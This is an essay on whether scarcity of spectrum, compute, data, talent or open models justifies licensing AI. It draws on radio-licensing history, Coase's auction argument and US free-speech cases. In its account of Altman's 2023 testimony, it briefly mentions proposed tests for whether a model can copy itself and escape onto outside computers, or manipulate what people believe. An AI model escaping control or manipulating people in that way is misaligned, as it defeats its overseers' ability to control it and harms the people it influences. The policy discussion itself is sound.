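# Scarcity as a justification for licensing AI: radio spectrum, computing power, data, skilled people and open models

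## What a licence is and how scarcity entered the AI debate

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license driving, selling alcohol, practising medicine, running a nuclear reactor and transmitting on a radio frequency. Since 2023 politicians, executives and scholars have argued over whether governments should also license the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Radio licences exist partly because there are fewer usable frequencies than people who want them, so part of the argument is about whether AI models, or the computing power, data and skilled people needed to build them, are scarce in the same way. If any of them are, the radio precedent may apply to AI; otherwise, a government that wants to license AI needs another reason.

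### What a licence does

A licensing law bans an activity for everyone except permit holders, and usually attaches duties to the permit. Tom Wheeler, who from 2013 to 2017 chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the airwaves, describes licences this way in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He puts exclusion first but holds that the duties matter more to the public. He cites a 1217 revision of Magna Carta that required a licence to transfer crown lands, and the English Parliament's decision in 1552 to require licences for alehouses to curb "abuses and disorders". Parliament wanted control over the people who ran alehouses and was not responding to a shortage of them.

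Whether the authority caps the number of permits matters a great deal in a debate about scarcity. With a limited-number licence, the authority issues only so many and turns away some qualified applicants. New York's taxi medallions work like this, so a careful, insured and solvent applicant can still find that the city has none left to issue. A qualification licence, such as a driving licence, is open to every applicant who meets a standard, however many others already hold one. A shortage can explain a limited-number licence, since somebody has to choose when there is not enough to go round. It does little to explain a qualification licence, which normally rests on the harm that an unqualified person might do.

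In discussions of AI, "licence" often means a copyright licence, which is a rights holder's permission to use a work, a dataset or a model on stated terms. Meta granted one when it released its LLaMA models for others to use with some restrictions, and no public authority had to approve. Someone who breaks those terms has a dispute with Meta, whereas driving without a licence breaks a public prohibition even if no private person objects.

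### What it means for something to be scarce

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it, or a worse version of it, for others. Sandwiches are rival, unlike theorems. A good is excludable when people can be kept from using it at reasonable cost. A cinema seat is excludable because staff can turn people away at the door, but it is very hard to stop people from watching fireworks over a city. A good can have one property without the other. A film on a subscription service is excludable without being rival, and fish in the open sea are rival although nobody can easily keep boats away. A radio frequency is also rival, because two stations transmitting on it in the same area interfere with each other.

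People use "scarce" for two different conditions. Physical scarcity is a limit, set by nature or technology, on how many people can use a resource at once without spoiling it. A small harbour holds only so many boats, whatever their owners are willing to pay. A good is economically scarce if it costs money and not everyone can afford it. Grand pianos are scarce in this sense, but makers build more when more people can pay for them. Nearly everything in a shop is economically scarce, so if that were enough to justify a licence, a government could license pianos. Much of the disagreement over AI depends on which kind of scarcity a speaker means, which speakers seldom specify.

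### Models, compute and openness

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which engineers adjust by running the model over huge amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

Compute is the processing that chips do to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is used to make the model, and inference compute is used each time someone puts a question to it. Anyone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, by owning or renting suitable chips.

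An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and the training code. An open-source model, strictly speaking, also comes with the code and the information about its data that an outsider would need to study, change and rebuild it. In practice, people use "open source" much more loosely. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found "purists", who reserve the term for releases that meet strict criteria, with one camp insisting on code, data and weights together, and "pragmatists", who value any useful release, including open weights. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan more or less equates "open source" with "open weight".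 Wheeler's essay refers to open-source models throughout and gives LLaMA as the leading example, though by the strict definition LLaMA is an open-weight model.

### Altman's proposal

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set off the argument over licensing AI with a proposal unrelated to scarcity. Testifying before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, he said in his opening statement that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability, according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023).

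The version that people quote came later, in answer to Senator John Kennedy. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for instance a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
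3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported the idea of a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing would fall. Altman said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate what people believe or do, and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face a lighter framework, but with some rules, because, as he told another senator, a smaller model can still cause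 great harm.

Altman was describing a qualification licence, with tests that a developer would have to pass and no quota. He justified it by the danger of AI, and that fits the comparisons favoured at the hearing by him and his fellow witness Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry. When Senator Peter Welch likened building an AI system to building a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy. Senator Mazie Hirono did raise the FCC, asking whether the witnesses had in mind something like it or like the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Altman took up neither comparison. He replied that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that such powerful technology should be treated as seriously as other very powerful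 technologies. Marcus answered the same question by naming the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

Altman did mention scarcity at the hearing, but for other purposes. In response to a concern about companies that design products to hold users' attention, he said OpenAI was so short of GPUs, the chips that train and run models, that it would rather people used its products less. He also told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few firms would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in that because the authorities would have fewer firms to watch. Having fewer firms to watch would make a rule easier to enforce, but it is not a reason to have the rule.

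Altman soon moved away from the proposal. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony of May 2025, which emphasised American innovation and entrepreneurship, as very different from what he had said two years earlier. By then, though, licensing had become an established option in the debate, and the best-known objection from a former licensing official had been made more than a year before.

### Wheeler's reply

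Wheeler published his essay on 12 February 2024. Its argument about open models, with the steps pulled apart, goes roughly like this:

1. A licence excludes everyone who does not hold one, and it places duties on those who do.
2. The FCC's licences, of which there are more than three million, were meant to stop signals from interfering with one another and to set enforceable standards for using them.
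3. Altman's licence would bind only "Big AI", Wheeler's name for the few companies with very large proprietary models.
4. Below them is "Small AI", a multitude of developers who build on free models that are less powerful but good enough for many purposes.
5. Since these models are there for the taking, "AI algorithms are not a scarce commodity like the airwaves".
6. Since anyone can also modify and run them without asking, a licence for the largest models leaves a large hole, much as pirate stations broadcast without a permit.
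7. The government should therefore set standards of behaviour for everyone who offers AI, and create an agency to enforce them, instead of relying on a licence for a handful of firms.

Wheeler calls Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supports the standards and the agency but objects to the licence. He also argues that licences enrich incumbents, an objection that would apply even if no open models had been released.

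Steps 5 and 6 of the essay are separate claims. Step 5 is that the reason for licensing radio does not carry over to AI, because radio licences answered a shortage and open models mean that AI has no such shortage. Step 6 is that people can get round a licence, whatever the reason for it. Either can be true without the other. The pirates Wheeler mentions broadcast illegally even though the airwaves are scarce, while police enforce driving licences fairly well even though there is no shortage of permission to drive.

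The claim about justification addresses a reason that Altman did not give. He wanted a licence because powerful models might do great harm, and showing that models are plentiful does not show that they are harmless. If anything, a dangerous thing is worse when there is more of it. The claim would count against Altman only if shortage were the only good ground for a licence. Wheeler never says this, and his example of alehouses is evidence against it.

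The scarcity point takes up only one sentence in a passage about whether licensing is practical, and he knows that Altman's case for licensing rested on danger. Elsewhere in the essay he quotes Altman's warning that the technology could "go quite wrong", and replies that more immediate problems with AI will appear long before any hypothetical apocalypse. Existing law already forbids some of the more immediate harms, such as fraud and discrimination, whether or not anyone uses AI to commit them. For AI's newer effects, he wants standards of behaviour that bind every provider.

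The claim about escape is the stronger objection to Altman's plan. If models that anyone can copy are dangerous enough to matter, a licence that binds only a few large developers will miss part of the danger. The size of that part depends on what the free models can do. Altman's plan assumed that lighter rules would be safe for models below his threshold.

### The counterclaim

Those who think that scarcity does apply to AI reply to Wheeler that, although a finished model may cost nothing to copy, making a new one takes chips, data and skilled people, all of which are scarce. Wheeler himself argued in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (June 2023) that the companies with the most data have an advantage in AI and that their computing power is a further barrier to entry. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports him as saying that three companies control two-thirds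 of the cloud computing capacity in the United States. Lee and colleagues cite work by David Gray Widder and others arguing that even the most open releases leave research and development in few hands, because the work still needs computing on the scale of a data centre. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned at the 2023 hearing that the companies' scientists would easily outmatch any new agency that lacked scientific expertise of its own. Nobel and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these arguments with Wheeler's point by treating compute, data, weights and human labour as separate components of an AI system, each of which can be more or less open than the rest. Weights could then be abundant while the means of producing them stayed scarce. None of these authors concludes from this that governments should license AI as they license radio, and Wheeler's own worry is about competition. It is also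 far from clear that computing capacity is scarce just because three companies own most of it.

Scarcity can play three parts in an argument about licensing, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can be the reason for a licence, as people say of radio. It can make a licence enforceable, as when only a few firms have the chips to build a frontier model and an inspector knows where to find them. The licence can also create scarcity, a risk Marcus raised at the hearing when he warned of burdens that only the big players could carry.

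To judge whether scarcity justifies licensing AI, one has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Why did governments license radio frequencies, and how much of the reason was shortage?
2. What have courts accepted as scarcity, and what have they turned away?
3. What would a claim of scarcity have to show before it justified a licence for anything?
4. Are open-weight models scarce by that standard?
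5. Is computing power?
6. Is training data?
7. Are skilled people?
8. If one of the inputs is scarce, does that justify licensing the model, or only some measure aimed at the input?
9. If scarcity fails as a ground, can danger carry a licence alone, and how far could such a licence reach once the weights are public?

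## Why radio frequencies were licensed

The US government licensed radio because stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area can ruin each other's signals. People generally accept this but disagree about whether officials had to choose the users, since courts, prices and better equipment can also prevent interference.

### How one station spoils another

A radio station sends out an electromagnetic wave and varies it to carry sound. AM stations vary its strength and FM stations vary its frequency, which is the number of times the wave repeats each second. A station at 100 megahertz (MHz) sends a wave that repeats about 100 million times a second. An aerial picks up every wave that reaches it, and the tuner filters out most frequencies other than the chosen one.

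If two stations use the same frequency, their waves pass through each other unharmed, but a receiver cannot separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one, so the listener hears distortion or the wrong programme. Engineers call this interference. Westling (2026) points out in *The Invisible Infrastructure* that a transmission does not use up the frequency. It can interfere with other users only while it lasts, and afterwards the frequency is as usable as before.

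The wanted signal has to be stronger than the interfering one by a margin that depends on the receiver. Engineers give this margin in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB multiplies power by ten, so 20 dB means 100 times the power. According to Radio World's *Standards of FM Allocation and Interference*, the margin for two FM stations on the same frequency is 20 dB. The FCC's *Prohibited overlap* (2019), a rule for noncommercial stations, uses the same margin.

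Suppose stations A and B transmit with equal power on the same frequency over flat, open country. A signal spreads over a larger area as it travels, so its power falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a receiver gets a quarter of the power. For a listener at distance *a* from station A and *b* from station B, A's signal is (*b*/*a*)² times as strong as B's. If the listener needs A's signal to be at least 100 times as strong, *b* must be at least ten times *a*. A listener 5 km from station A therefore needs station B to be at least 50 km away.

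If this listener lives on the straight road between the stations, the stations must be 55 km apart. Each station can then be heard clearly for 5 km along the road, and neither can be heard clearly in the 45 km between. The stations cannot both extend their reach by raising power. If A doubles its power, its reach along the road grows to about 6.8 km and B's shrinks to about 3.6 km. If B then doubles its power too, both reaches return to 5 km and both stations pay more for electricity.

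Near the ground, signals usually fade faster than this because hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth obstruct them. A distant station therefore interferes less than the calculation suggests, but the required distances are still large. The FCC's *FM Station Separation Requirements*, as they stood in 2008, required two stations on the same frequency to be at least 115 km apart if both belonged to the weakest commercial class and 290 km apart if both belonged to the strongest.

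These distances and the width of a channel determine how many stations a city can have. The FM band runs from 88 to 108 MHz and each channel is 200 kilohertz (kHz) wide, according to eCFR's *FM technical definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. That makes 100 channels, but one city cannot use them all, because tuners are imperfect and a strong station leaks into the channels beside it. By the ratios that Radio World gives, an unwanted signal 400 or 600 kHz away interferes only when it is about 10,000 times stronger than the wanted one. This happens easily within a city, where someone who lives 200 metres from one transmitter and 20 km from another of equal power receives the nearer one 10,000 times more strongly.

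The FCC table therefore required stations with frequencies 400 or 600 kHz apart to be at least 31 km from each other, with the minimum rising to 105 km for the strongest stations. As a result, stations in the same city are normally 800 kHz apart, on every fourth channel, which leaves room for about 25. According to Radio World's *When Markets Collide*, most FM stations in New York and Philadelphia follow this pattern. Each city's stations use channels between those used in the other, such as 101.9 MHz for WFAN in New York and 102.1 MHz for WIOQ in Philadelphia.

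The figure of 25 results partly from rules as well as from natural limits. The protection ratios come from very old receiver tests. The FCC has also decided that low-power FM stations need not protect stations three channels away, according to an order that REC Networks reproduces, so a small station can fit where a big one may not.

### From the 1912 Act to the Radio Act of 1927

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 for point-to-point messages, such as those between ships and the shore. When broadcasting began to grow rapidly around 1920, the Commerce Department, under Secretary Herbert Hoover, extended the Act to cover it and issued licences to stations. Moss and Fein (2003) report in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that by the mid-1920s a licence lasted only 90 days, but the department treated it as belonging to the station's equipment, so anyone who bought a station could normally expect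 to keep its frequency. People who wanted to broadcast bought existing stations, which created a market in frequencies that Congress had not planned.

Federal courts then ruled against the department's licensing policy in 1923 and, in 1926, denied it the authority even to assign wavelengths and hours of operation. Hoover did not appeal. Stations could now move to frequencies that others were already using, and the airwaves fell into disorder.

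Later in 1926 a judge offered a remedy in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. An established station had sued a "wave jumper", a newcomer that had moved too close to its frequency. The judge ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kHz away because the older station had used the frequency first. The ruling followed the principle of homesteading, by which settlers gained title to empty land by working it.

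Congress opposed private ownership of the spectrum, and before the end of 1926 both houses had rushed through a joint resolution against such claims. The U.S. Code's *Radio Act of 1927*, which became law on 23 February 1927, allowed people the use of channels for limited periods, "but not the ownership thereof". The same words remain in the U.S. Code's *47 USC 301*. The Act created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence when it found that this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC took over its work in 1934.

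Supporters of the Act, including the Supreme Court in 1943, took the chaos of 1926 as proof that radio could not work unless the government chose who could transmit. Critics reply that the chaos began when nobody could keep others off a frequency, and that enforceable rights like those in *Oak Leaves* would have ended it just as well. The economist Thomas Hazlett also argues that Hoover wanted to pressure Congress into passing the law he had sought for years, and so let the disorder continue.

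The episode shows that someone must be able to keep stations off a frequency, but not whether that should be a commission or a court. Congress acted within months of *Oak Leaves*, before anyone could find out whether judges could keep order one lawsuit at a time. The Chicago area alone had more than forty stations, so at least 780 pairs might have had disputes.

### Coase's argument

Ronald Coase, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, made the best-known attack on the official reasoning and suggested selling frequencies. Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, had already proposed in 1951 that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder, and Medema (2021) finds that Coase had come across the idea by 1956.

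Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, rejected the claim that the government must regulate radio because there are not enough frequencies for everyone who wants one. He wrote that it was "a commonplace of economics" that almost all resources are limited and scarce. If scarcity meant that officials had to choose the users, they would also have to choose who gets land, steel and plumbers' time. Some mechanism must decide among the claimants, and in the American economy it is usually price. People who value a thing at more than its price buy it, the rest go without or use something else, and no commission has to compare their merits.

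Coase thought prices would be especially useful for radio because so many kinds of user wanted frequencies. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reproduces his list of examples: the police, a taxi service, an oil company exploring for deposits, a film company keeping in touch with its stars, and a broadcasting station. An official has no good way to tell whether a frequency would be more useful to the taxi service or the oil company. If both have to pay, each must consider what the frequency is worth to it.

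Coase argued that interference was not peculiar to radio. If one person grows wheat on a field while another uses it as a car park, he wrote, the result is much the same as when two stations use one frequency. Society avoids this by giving somebody an exclusive right to the field. The owner can then farm it, park cars on it or sell it, and no federal commission needs to choose who farms it. Coase wanted similar rights in frequencies. The government would define, auction and enforce the rights, and buyers would decide how to use them.

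His scheme would remove the official who decides which applicants deserve a frequency. Transmitting on somebody else's frequency would still be unlawful, and no more stations could operate in one place than before.

A year later Coase generalised the argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbour's crops. For the stations on the road, suppose that doubling station A's power would earn it an extra $30,000 a year and cost station B $50,000. If the law protects B's signal, A will not raise its power, because B's consent would cost at least $50,000. If the law lets A do as it likes, B can pay A, say, $40,000 to leave its power alone, and both are better off than if A had gone ahead. A's power stays the same either way, and the law affects only whether B has to pay. This assumes that making and enforcing the bargain costs nothing,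 which is roughly true for two stations that know each other but far from true for forty stations and a million listeners.

*The Anticommons in HD* (2012) recounts that when Coase took his proposal to the FCC in 1959, he was asked, "Is this all a big joke?"

### Replies to Coase

Prices can allocate frequencies even though their supply, unlike that of pianos, is fixed. A fixed supply makes a good expensive, and, as Westling observes, higher licence prices cannot create more frequencies. But nobody can make more land in the middle of Manhattan either, and buyers and sellers allocate that land by price.

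A more damaging criticism is that Coase got the history wrong. He thought Congress made a mistake in 1927 because it did not see that property rights could deal with interference. Hazlett, who shares Coase's enthusiasm for auctions, has shown that lawmakers knew about property rights and rejected them. By his account, the Act was a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for barriers against new competitors, while politicians gained influence over a powerful medium.

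Moss and Fein agree that Congress acted deliberately but attribute better motives to it. They quote a series of lawmakers who feared that a few owners would gain control of political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas made the argument most clearly in 1926. He said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but if a trust bought the radio stations, which are limited in number, the public could not set up others. Senator James Couzens worried that someone could monopolise radio in Chicago by buying up its stations.

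Politicians may present self-interest as concern for democracy, but Moss and Fein have one piece of evidence that does not rely on speeches. The Act barred foreigners from holding broadcast licences, which reduced the number of possible buyers for existing stations. That would be an odd provision in a law written to benefit station owners.

Moss and Fein give the best reply to Coase. They argue that Congress acted because frequencies were scarce and broadcasting carried great political power, and that property rights would have been enough if either condition had been missing. They compare frequencies to votes. A market in votes would clear, but hardly anyone would consider that sufficient reason to allow the sale of votes. Their argument therefore doesn't support licensing on the grounds of scarcity alone. It also supports limiting how many stations one owner may hold at least as well as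 it supports having a commission choose the owners, and a government could combine such a limit with an auction.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

The United States later tried three ways of choosing among applicants. Hazlett (1998), a firm supporter of auctions, gives the history in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

For more than half a century after 1927, the government awarded contested licences through comparative hearings. Applicants argued before the commission about which of them would better serve the public interest, and the winner paid nothing. Since owners could later sell their stations, a free licence was often a valuable gift. Hazlett objects to the waste, but he also thinks the hearings gave officials power over broadcasters. The constitution limited what the government could openly require in programmes, but broadcasters had a reason to please officials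 who awarded licences at their discretion. Proposals to charge for licences or sell them dated back to 1927, and he thinks this power helps to explain why Congress put off auctions for so long.

The FCC had more than 1,400 cellular telephone licences to award, two in each of 734 local markets, and could not hold hearings to compare every applicant for each. Congress had refused to allow auctions, but in 1981 it permitted lotteries, which the FCC used for cellular licences from 1984 to 1989. Applicants were supposed to prove that they had the money and skill to run a telephone network, but this test did not keep out people who had no intention of running one. Firms known as application mills soon produced the paperwork for anyone who wanted to enter, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence in the draw. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between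 $500 million and $1 billion on applying.

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993, for subscription services but not for over-the-air radio and television. The first, for ten nationwide licences for a narrowband mobile service, began on 25 July 1994. It ended four days later, after 47 rounds, and raised $617 million. By April 1996 total sales had passed $20 billion, though some of that money was paid late because the FCC had given small businesses generous credit in one large auction and several winners declared bankruptcy. An auction of mobile frequencies that closed in 2021 drew more than $81 billion in gross bids, according to Westling.

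Coase was right that prices could ration frequencies. But even with auctions, the government, through the FCC, still decided how many licences to sell and what service each was for. Hazlett describes the licences as permits for a particular use. A television station, for example, could not stop broadcasting and use its frequencies for mobile telephones.

Bids are also a poor guide to the value of uses that earn no money. Westling gives weather satellites, military radar and open Wi-Fi networks as examples. He still considers auctions generally the best method when a few operators compete for exclusive licences. He works for the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies on both sides of such questions.

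### Sharing without licences

A frequency does not always have to be reserved for one user, although hearings, lotteries and auctions are all based on the assumption that it does. Home Wi-Fi routers, for example, are radio transmitters, and neighbours run them on the same band without licences.

This works mainly because the signals are weak. If we divide every distance in the example of the two FM stations by a thousand, a laptop 5 metres from its router needs the next router on that channel to be 50 metres away. Wi-Fi does not use FM's margin of 20 dB, but the geometry is the same, so an area with room for one transmitter with a reach of 5 km has room for a million with a reach of 5 metres. Walls also help by blocking signals, particularly at higher frequencies. ITIF's *Good and Bad Reasons for Allocating Spectrum* (2023), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes another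 technique, listen-before-talk, in which a device checks whether the channel is busy and waits if it is. This suits a laptop, which sends data in short bursts, but not a station that broadcasts all day.

Supporters of unlicensed bands call them a commons, after the pastures that villagers once shared. The usual objection to a commons is that everyone overuses it because nobody gains by holding back. The government deals with part of that problem by limiting the transmitting power of Wi-Fi devices, which regulates the equipment without requiring its users to hold a licence.

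ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports both unlicensed bands and auctions, though he is often cited against unlicensed bands. He held that markets cost money to run and are not worth having where they cost more than they save. ITIF points out that the FCC could in theory sell each household the Wi-Fi frequencies inside its own walls. The right would be worth almost nothing to anyone outside, and the paperwork would be enormous.

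Users of an unlicensed commons have no guarantee against interference. That matters little if a video pauses for a second, but it matters more to a company about to build a national telephone network. ITIF mentions that Amazon has sold private 5G networks partly as a way to avoid crowded Wi-Fi. Engineering cannot make room for everybody, because there is a limit to how much information a channel can carry. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that this limit depends on the channel's width and how far the signal stands above the noise. Better equipment brings a system closer to the limit but cannot raise it. Still, much of what looks like a natural shortage depends on how much power people use, how good their receivers are and what the rules allow. Westling distinguishes this technical scarcity from legal scarcity, which the government creates when it divides a band into a fixed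 number of licences.

### What the case of radio establishes

Scarcity alone does not justify licensing radio, even though radio is the standard example of licensing based on scarcity. As Coase pointed out, almost everything is scarce, and even Moss and Fein's defence of what Congress did relies on an argument about political power as well as scarcity.

A new radio transmitter can spoil reception for people many kilometres away who never agreed to it. By contrast, someone who buys the last piano in a shop leaves other customers without one but does not affect the pianos they already own. Interference is a reason for the government to step in when those affected cannot easily settle the matter themselves. Two stations might settle it with a contract, and weak devices such as routers need little more than rules about equipment. Forty powerful stations in one region, with a million listeners,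 need an authority to prevent interference between them, and a limited number of exclusive licences is a sensible way to do it.

This justifies giving somebody an exclusive right, but it doesn't determine who should have it or justify making the holder pass a test or serve the public. If Moss and Fein are right, Congress imposed a public-interest standard in 1927 mainly because it feared what a few owners could do with so much political influence.

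## What courts have accepted as scarcity

The public-interest standard of 1927 let officials attach duties to broadcasting licences, including some that affected what stations aired. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. Judges would almost certainly strike down a law that made newspapers apply for licences or told them what to print. But they have let the government treat broadcasters differently, mainly because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants to broadcast. Lawyers call this reasoning the scarcity doctrine.

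The scarcity doctrine serves only to overcome a free-speech objection to licensing. Congress did not need it to license nuclear reactors, and would need it to license AI only if building or releasing a model counts as speech.

### The networks' challenge of 1943

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the free-speech objection to radio licensing in *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* (1943), a dispute about contracts between networks and local stations. The FCC had decided that the national networks had too much control over the local stations that carried their programmes. According to the case's official summary, it responded with rules that it would refuse a licence to a station whose contract with a network stopped it from carrying other networks' programmes, lasted more than two years, or kept it from rejecting programmes it reasonably thought unsuitable.

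NBC argued that radio deserved as much protection as the press. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected this argument in one paragraph. He reasoned that if the rules abridged free speech, so did every refusal of a licence, and the FCC had to refuse some people because "radio inherently is not available to all".

The rules governed business arrangements, not what stations broadcast. But Frankfurter also wrote that the FCC was more than a traffic policeman, because Congress had told it to decide what the traffic on the airwaves should consist of. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* describes the ruling as the cornerstone of the FCC's later rules on content. But Frankfurter said the case would be wholly different if the FCC chose among applicants by their political views.

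### Red Lion

One of those later rules was the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and give each side fair treatment. On 27 November 1964 WGCB, a Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, carried a 15-minute broadcast by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a hostile book about Senator Barry Goldwater, and said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

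In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), all the U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part sided with the FCC. Justice Byron White gave the example of 100 people who want licences when there are only 10 frequencies. All 100 have the same claim, but the government must turn 90 away if anyone is to hear anything. White reasoned that the 10 licensees have no better constitutional right to speak by radio than the others, so the government may require them to act partly on the others' behalf. He thought the government could even have made applicants share each frequency by the day or the week, and that a duty to offer reply time after a personal attack was much milder.

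White distinguished this shortage from an ordinary lack of "know-how and equipment." That lack might keep many people off the air, he wrote, but only a tiny fraction of those who had both could broadcast at once without drowning each other out. His argument depends on the people who have the money and skill to broadcast but still can't.

The broadcasters replied that whatever had been true in 1927, the shortage was over. The U.S. Supreme Court cited FCC figures for commercial television showing that, in the ten largest markets, stations held or had applied for all 40 of the older VHF channels and 44 of the 45 newer UHF ones. Channels were less scarce across the hundred largest markets, where 84 of 297 UHF channels were still free. White also argued that even where channels were free, established stations had an advantage in their loyal audiences and network contracts, and that they owed this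 advantage to the government, which had picked them when fewer channels were available.

In a footnote, he also declined to rule on two arguments. The first was that broadcasting might be economically scarce, in the sense that a market can support only so many stations, even if technology had removed the physical limit. The second was that Congress may act to multiply the voices the public hears even if nothing is scarce. Accepting either argument would have made the ruling far easier to extend to other media.

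The hundred applicants in White's example were asking for free frequencies. Coase would have said that only ten would apply if the price were high enough. That is a good objection to having officials choose the winners, but it does not fully answer White's point about licensees' duties, because an auction would still leave ninety people without a frequency.

### Newspapers

Five years later the Court considered almost the same duty for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation, was running for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer than it. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's replies, and he sued.

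His lawyers made about the best possible case for economic scarcity. In 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, a dissenter could start a paper or print a pamphlet cheaply. By the 1970s chains and other groups owned nearly half of American dailies, with about three-fifths of the circulation, and only 4 per cent of large cities had effective competition between papers. The costs that had closed so many newspapers also made it almost impossible to start one. The lawyers argued that the few who owned the press therefore owed the public some access to it.

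In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger set all this out over several pages and did not dispute it. But he held, for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, that however valid the complaint was, a law that makes editors print what they would rather leave out violates the First Amendment. Such a law penalises a newspaper for what it has published, and editors may respond by avoiding controversy.

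Burger never mentioned *Red Lion*. He came closest when he conceded that a newspaper does not face a broadcaster's technological limits on time. But he added that a newspaper cannot keep adding pages indefinitely, and he counted this against the right-of-reply law because a compulsory reply costs money or displaces other material. Limited column space therefore helped to defeat a duty to share, although the limited number of stations had supported one in *Red Lion*. White, who had written *Red Lion*, agreed with the result and added that a newspaper "is not a public utility".

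Both rules compelled a private company to carry an opponent's reply at its own expense, so their effect on the speaker does not easily explain why the two decisions differed. The cases did differ in why other people could not answer for themselves. Cook could not open a station on WGCB's frequency however much money he had, whereas Tornillo lacked only the money to start a newspaper.

### Cable and the internet

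Cable television was a harder case because a cable company controls the only wire into many homes. A 1992 law required larger cable systems to reserve up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations, and cable companies challenged it in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). The government asked the Supreme Court to review the law as leniently as it reviewed broadcast regulation. The Court refused because cable signals do not interfere with one another as broadcasts do, and engineers were quickly removing the limit on the number of channels. The government also argued that the cable market did not work properly. The Court replied that this could not by itself lower the constitutional standard, because the government could then have used the same argument against newspapers.

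The government won in the end, though. Because the law did not depend on what any programme said, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which *The Logic of Scarcity* (Benjamin 2002) describes as the usual test for content-neutral speech rules. Under this test, the government must show an important or substantial interest and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four, partly because a cable company could use its control of the wire to shut out competing stations. The law therefore still had to pass an ordinary First Amendment test, and the concentrated market gave the government a reason that could meet it.

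In the internet case, *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down most of a federal law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online or to display it where they could see it. The Court considered two of the features of broadcasting that might have justified such a law, the shortage of frequencies and the way programmes enter the home uninvited, and found that the internet had neither. Trouillard (2024), in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, quotes its conclusion that the internet could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity", because anyone with a telephone line could become a town crier. Wheeler draws the same contrast between AI algorithms and the airwaves.

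In these cases the Court has relaxed the normal standard because of scarcity only where a physical limit kept willing and able speakers from using a medium at the same time. It has not accepted high costs and few owners as sufficient reason.

### Critics of the doctrine

Hardly anyone outside the courts defends treating spectrum and print differently because of scarcity. Benjamin, a law professor, wrote in 2002 that it was hard to find any economist or law professor who did. Some critics, such as Coase and Hazlett, want less regulation of broadcasting. Others, such as Cass Sunstein and Owen Fiss, think government may promote healthy public debate in any medium, including newspapers.

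Benjamin accepted the doctrine for the sake of argument and used it against the government. In January 2000 the FCC created a service for low-power radio stations on unused frequencies, and in December Congress cut most of it back. Benjamin argued that if judges are lenient with the government because frequencies are scarce, they have no reason to be lenient when the government makes frequencies scarcer. He compared keeping frequencies unused to licensing printing presses and then keeping some of them idle. In his view, a refusal to let anyone use a frequency should have to pass intermediate scrutiny, and usually only a risk of real interference would justify it.

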